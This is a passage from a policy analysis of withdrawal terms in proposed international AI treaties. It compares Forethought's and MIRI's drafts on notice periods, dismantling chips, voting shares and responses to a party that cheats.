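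Forethought's draft treaty has no article on withdrawal. A member could probably still leave under the Vienna Convention's default rule, with at least twelve months' notice, because Waldock thought that states could withdraw from the founding charters of international organisations. The draft describes itself as an interim arrangement, with permanent terms to follow within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. It has no provision for what happens if the members cannot agree on those terms.

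The main barriers to leaving are physical. All founding members would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. Each would also hold only part of the encrypted model weights, so a departing member could not simply take a working model with it. Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept the shared switches. A milder alternative would let each founding member destroy only its own chips if it thought the others were breaking the agreement.

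Leaving would have milder consequences than under the MIRI draft. A non-member that respects the limit on training and does not attack members is "in good standing". It would receive a share of the profits and could buy access to some of the project's models, but would lose influence over decisions and the right to buy the best chips. A country not in good standing would lose all trade related to AI. These terms give a former member a reason to behave well after it leaves, whereas MIRI's draft relies almost entirely on threats.

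The United States would have less reason to leave Forethought's project than any other member. It would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone and to block major ones, which need two-thirds. This voting share might persuade it to join, but it makes the project less attractive to everyone else. Forethought presents the proposal as unfinished, and its author has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable.

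### Notice against the pace of AI

A notice period that suits a trade treaty may be too long or too short for AI. A state that gave 90 days' notice on 1 September 2026, the day OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model, would have left on 30 November. Between those dates, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. With twelve months' notice, the state would have to stay until September 2027. If AI progress were running at double its earlier pace, as that threshold describes, there would be as much progress in those twelve months as in two earlier years.

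A working treaty would have stopped its members from training such models, but countries outside the treaty, or cheating within it, could keep advancing while an honest member waited to leave. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a hidden cluster could match what one about 1.3 times its size could have done 90 days earlier, and what one three times its size could have done twelve months earlier. The treaty's ban on research is meant to prevent these gains, but a cheating state would presumably ignore it too.

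The period after the exit takes effect matters more to the remaining members. The table shows how long a state would need to complete a forbidden training run with the chips it still had, assuming they run at half their maximum speed.

| Chips left (H100 or equivalent) | Run at the 10²⁴ limit | Run 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 400 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 8 months |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 23 days |

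A state that left with 100,000 chips could complete the larger run in less than a month, whether it had given 90 days' notice or a year's. Notice gives the other members time to negotiate or prepare, but the state would need longer to complete the run if its chips had been dismantled. If the world also gave up its existing chips and the industry that makes them, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They do not propose this, because they want people to be able to keep using today's AI.

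A country with a million such chips would have to disable about 2,700 a day to finish in twelve months, or 11,000 a day to finish in 90 days. Either rate seems possible, though shipping the chips abroad intact would take more planning. Proving that none are missing is much harder. If the country hid 1 per cent of them, it would have 10,000 left, enough to reach the treaty's limit in under three days. The strongest argument for twelve months' notice is therefore that inspectors need the time to search, although the country would already have decided to leave.

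### What leaving should cost

MIRI's team argues that a treaty against superintelligence needs barriers to withdrawal because one exit could set off others. If a large country left to race towards superintelligence, its rivals might feel they had to race too. On this view, a treaty that states can leave with little penalty offers no protection when one of them decides to race, which is the most important case.

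The objection to making exit costly is that governments consider the cost of leaving before they sign. Suppose a treaty is worth 20 to a government, but leaving would require it to dismantle its data centres, at a cost of 100. It should sign only if it thinks the chance of ever having to leave is below 20 per cent. If leaving cost only 10, it would gain from signing however likely it was to leave. But at that lower cost, a government that expected to gain 50 from racing to develop AI would leave as soon as it could.

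Dismantling would also cost some countries far more than others. The United States and China would give up enormous investments, while a country with no large clusters would have almost nothing to dismantle. This may be appropriate, since the countries with the most chips are the most dangerous if they leave, but the treaty also needs both the United States and China to sign. The American negotiators of the 1963 test ban needed an exit clause to satisfy the Senate, even though leaving that treaty required no disarmament.

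Article XV of MIRI's draft is designed for states that leave in order to race, but it would mostly constrain states that leave for other reasons. A state that used the article to race would have to announce its plans a year ahead and then destroy the chips it needed. It would do better to cheat in secret, or to openly stop complying and dare the others to respond.

One of those reasons is discovering that another party is cheating. If the United States found strong evidence of a secret Chinese project, Article XV would require it to wait a year and dismantle its own clusters before leaving, while the Chinese project continued. In Scher and colleagues' version, it could not even count on an inspection of the suspected site, which would require both countries' agreement. It could still take protective actions, such as sabotaging or bombing Chinese data centres, but these would be far more dangerous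 than suspending a treaty.

The United States might instead claim a right to suspend the treaty because of China's material breach. A secret superintelligence project would surely be serious enough to justify suspension under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, and Article XV does not rule this out. Article 60 would give an honest party a faster way out, but a dishonest party could also use it to avoid the more burdensome exit by accusing a rival. The draft would be stronger if it provided for a temporary suspension after a proven breach and specified who decides whether a breach has occurred.

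Easy exit terms might also be acceptable at first and become stricter later. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path that begins with declarations and shared information, continues with advance notice of large training runs, and reaches binding limits only after the United States and China have tested ways of checking compliance. Leaving during the early stages would do little harm, so governments could join on easy exit terms and add the duty to dismantle once inspectors could find most of the chips. The drawback is that AI would keep improving during the early stages, and Scher and colleagues expect more powerful models and more widely scattered chips to make any later agreement harder to enforce.
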